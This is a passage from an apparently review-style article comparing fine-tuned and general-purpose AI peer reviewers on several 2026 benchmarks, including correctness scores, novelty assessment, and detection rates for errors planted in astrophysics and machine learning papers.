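A detailed, well-supported review can still be wrong. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, tried to measure correctness without treating every human review as right. They collected 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and had language models split the reviews into separate opinions. When an author or another reviewer disputed an opinion, a model used the meta-review to decide who was right. Deng and colleagues dropped the opinions that the model judged wrong.

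For a third of the papers, GPT-5-Mini then compared AI reviews with the remaining opinions on the same topic. For example, it compared comments on experiments only with human comments on experiments. It skipped topics that no human had written about, so the AI was not penalized for raising them. One human review per paper went through the same test as a baseline.

| Reviewer | Correctness (1–5) | Verifiability (1–5) | Range of topics, compared with all of a paper's human reviewers |
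|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 3.55 | 2.38 | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.91 | 3.16 | 84% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 3.47 | 2.07 | 49% |
| CycleReviewer-70B | 3.40 | 1.90 | 51% |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 3.38 | 2.79 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.24 | 1.72 | 62% |

All three fine-tuned reviewers scored slightly below the human reviewer on correctness. DeepReviewer's reasons were easier to check than the human's, and it covered many more topics, but its points agreed with the human's a little less often than OpenReviewer's did. This fits the tests by DeepReviewer's makers, in which its reviews stood out more for detail and advice than for accuracy.

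"Correctness" here still means agreement with human reviewers, although the reference contains fewer disputed opinions. This favors models trained to imitate reviewers. The papers also come from conferences and years that overlap with the training data of all three, and a model that had memorized a paper's reviews would score well. When Deng and colleagues used the rejected opinions as the reference, the gap between human and AI reviewers narrowed substantially. The AI reviewers may therefore also reproduce the kinds of mistakes human reviewers make.

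The filtering is unreliable too. PhD students checked 50 papers and agreed with only 66.8% of the decisions on disputes between reviewers and authors, and with only 50% for rejected papers. It is often unclear from a negative meta-review who was right about a given point, and in such cases the students tended to side with the reviewer. Small differences in the correctness scores therefore mean little, but GPT-5.2's lead over the fine-tuned reviewers is larger (0.4 to 0.5 points). GPT-5-Mini may have favored a model from its own family, although Gemini 3 Pro's score of 3.69 was also above the human reviewer's.

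### Requests that don't match the training format

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave fine-tuned reviewers a different kind of request from the one they were trained to answer. It used 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, and took from each paper the sentences in which its authors described what was new, about five per paper. Eight fine-tuned models and eleven general-purpose ones had to assess the novelty and sort their comments into positive, neutral and negative.

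One measure was the share of human reviewers' points about novelty that a model also made, judged by similarity of meaning. GPT-4o reached 23%, CycleReviewer-70B 22%, DeepReviewer-14B 12% and OpenReviewer 6%. Some outputs were unusable because CycleReviewer-8B tended to repeat the same assessment and DeepReviewer sometimes produced an empty one. Reviewer2 did worst overall, and Wu and colleagues suspect that training on very specific prompts weakened its ability to follow other instructions.

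SEA-E, the part of SEA that writes reviews, did best on this measure, at 26%, and it was also fine-tuned. Its training data included papers on language processing, though Reviewer2's did as well.

The test is weak evidence of how well any of these models judge novelty. Five sentences of the authors' claims aren't enough to tell whether an idea is new, and DeepReviewer ran in Fast mode, without its literature search. Another measure rewards comments that closely match the authors' claims, and human reviewers scored lower on it than every general-purpose model. The broken outputs are more informative, because they suggest that an author who asks a fine-tuned reviewer a narrow question, such as whether the claims in the introduction are new, may get no useful answer even if the model can write a normal review of the paper.

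### The November 2026 audit

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put mistakes into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, so their test had known right answers, unlike the tests above. All 30 papers had appeared on arXiv after the training cutoffs of the models used, so no model could have memorized the original text.

They made four versions of each paper, one clean and three with mistakes. Each faulty version had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a typo or a contradiction. Across the three versions, each kind of error appeared once as subtle, once as clear and once as blatant. This gave 180 errors per field, except in astrophysics, which had 177 because one paper had too few equations.

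One of the astrophysics papers presents a faster way to analyze gravitational waves. It reports a speedup of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made the changes in this field, changed the 4 minutes to 6. A program confirmed that the altered passage occurred only once and that the paper still compiled. A reviewer can catch the error using numbers from a single sentence, because 13 hours is 780 minutes, and dividing that by 200 gives 3.9. Zubeldia and colleagues class this type of error as clear, the middle level.

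Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then compared each review with a record of the planted errors and decided by majority vote which errors the review had reported. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions on one paper without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models counted an error as reported and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

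| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, the auditors' own system | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
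| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The last two are the fine-tuned, open-weight reviewers. OpenReviewer found 5 of the 357 errors, and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, found 9. Each found less than 5% of even the blatant errors. One of the blatant errors was a statement that 40% of a set of models were inadmissible and the remaining 75% acceptable.

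The detector's low result is surprising because it comes from a project on finding errors in papers, and the setup may not have suited it. OpenReviewer received only the first 15 pages of each paper. This cutoff could have hidden some errors but not most, since the papers had at most 20 pages and half of the machine learning papers had nine or fewer.

The audit didn't include CycleReviewer or DeepReviewer. Retrained versions of the two models reported only 2% and 5% of the errors in ProReviewer's test, which is some reason to expect a similar result in the audit.

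Zubeldia and colleagues also counted false alarms on the clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of reported problems were clearly false, but the two fine-tuned reviewers had the highest false-alarm rates in both fields. The judges agreed much less about false alarms than about detections, because nobody knows every real fault in an unaltered paper.

Skepthical reads the cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to check numbers. However, GPT-5.5 was almost as good at finding errors when given a 471-word prompt listing the four kinds to look for. It found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, neither significantly different from Skepthical's rate. But in astrophysics, 17.1% of the problems it reported were false alarms, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's.

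### How well planted errors represent real ones

A planted error usually changes only one passage, so it contradicts the rest of the paper and a careful reader can find it. Many real errors create no such contradiction. For example, if a bug in the code affects every experiment, the abstract, tables and conclusion will all report the same wrong number. The best systems may therefore find a smaller share of real errors than the audit suggests. The audit is stronger evidence of the fine-tuned reviewers' weakness, because a model that misses a contradiction within one sentence is unlikely to detect a problem that requires reconstructing the experiment.

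The audit gives every error the same weight. Its subtle general errors include writing "affect" for "effect", which wouldn't change anyone's opinion of the science. In the machine learning papers, the more capable systems found 71% of these subtle errors but only 45% of the clear ones, such as a mismatch between the methods and the results. Zubeldia and colleagues point out that a typo is easier to spot. Their audit also left out novelty, importance and whether the experiments were adequate, which take up much of an ordinary review.

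No human reviewers took part in the audit, but they would probably have missed many of these errors too, since the medical reviewers in the 1998 experiment missed most of the planted weaknesses. Deng and colleagues found that a single reviewer comments on about 5 of the 23 topics in their classification. Even a reviewer who noticed that 6 minutes should be 4 might not think it worth mentioning.

OpenReviewer learned from reviews that seldom list such slips, so a perfect imitation of those reviews would also score poorly on the audit. The model still gives authors very little help in finding mistakes before submission.

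### Fine-tuning or old base models

OpenReviewer's base model dates from 2024 and has 8 billion parameters, while the audit's top-ranked systems use some of the largest commercial models of 2026. The audit didn't test the base models without fine-tuning, so it can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the difference in base models.

The closest comparison is between OpenReviewer and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, in Deng and colleagues' test. OpenReviewer scored 0.23 points higher on correctness and 0.35 higher on verifiability, but it covered fewer topics and was slightly less specific about which part of the paper it meant. The extra training seems to have made the reviews somewhat better, so the weakness of the base model probably explains much of the gap between OpenReviewer and GPT-5.2. DeepReviewer's checklist scores in *ReviewGrounder* also suggest that the base model matters,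 since they were far above GPT-4o's but only level with those of the newer Qwen3-32B.

A larger base model didn't help CycleReviewer much. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 3.52 on the checklists, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 3.10. Goyal and colleagues' judge gave them 1.95 and 1.87. This suggests that CycleReviewer is limited more by what it learned to write than by its size. However, the two versions may differ in more than size. *ReviewGrounder* lists Llama models as the base of both, while Wu and colleagues list a Mistral model for the smaller and a Qwen model for the larger.

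The share of errors a model finds also depends heavily on the task it is given. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1% of the errors in the machine learning papers when the prompt asked only for a referee report, and 48.9% with the 471-word prompt about kinds of error. OpenReviewer always writes a conference review, which may be why it missed some errors, although an 8-billion-parameter model would also be less able to check the mathematics.

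ProReviewer, which was trained differently and also has 8 billion parameters, scored 27% in its own test, so a small model doesn't have to miss nearly every error. The two reviewers' figures aren't directly comparable, because ProReviewer's base model is newer than OpenReviewer's and the tests used different errors. Zubeldia and colleagues have released their faulty papers, so other researchers could run OpenReviewer and the original Llama model on them with the same instructions. That would show whether fine-tuning made the model better or worse at finding errors.

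### Papers from other sciences

CycleReviewer, DeepReviewer and OpenReviewer were trained almost entirely on machine learning papers, and the audit is one of the few tests of such a model in a field far from machine learning. OpenReviewer found two errors in astrophysics and three in machine learning. Both counts are too low to show whether it performs worse in astrophysics.

The general-purpose models did worse in astrophysics. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 57.8% of the citation errors in machine learning but only 18.2% in astrophysics. Some of the machine learning errors were easier to find, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper. The models also seemed to have learned more of that field's literature. Skepthical, which downloads the cited papers, varied much less, finding 53.3% of the errors in machine learning and 46.7% in astrophysics. A reviewer that relies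 on what it learned in training, as CycleReviewer does, would probably be weakest in fields that its training data barely covered.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, including econometrics and genomics. The best combination was GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. It found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Six models running in the same tool together found 83.3%, so some models caught errors that others missed.

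This shows that prompted systems can find many errors in fields far from machine learning, but Nguyen and colleagues tested no fine-tuned reviewers. They also ran OpenAIReview as a public website, where its comments received 1.44 likes for every dislike. Users complained most often about false alarms and trivial points, which a system can produce even with a high detection rate.

The closest evidence for a model trained on reviews comes from the drafter in *ReviewGrounder*. Without the later steps, it scored 7.78 on ICLR papers and 6.94 on about 1,700 papers from NeurIPS, AAAI and two conferences on computer vision and multimedia. The full system scored 10.3 and 10.4, respectively. The drafter therefore seems to have lost some quality even in neighboring fields, while the general-purpose model that checked its drafts made up for the loss. Part of the drop could come from converting the non-ICLR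 papers from PDF with a text-recognition program, which can garble equations and tables.
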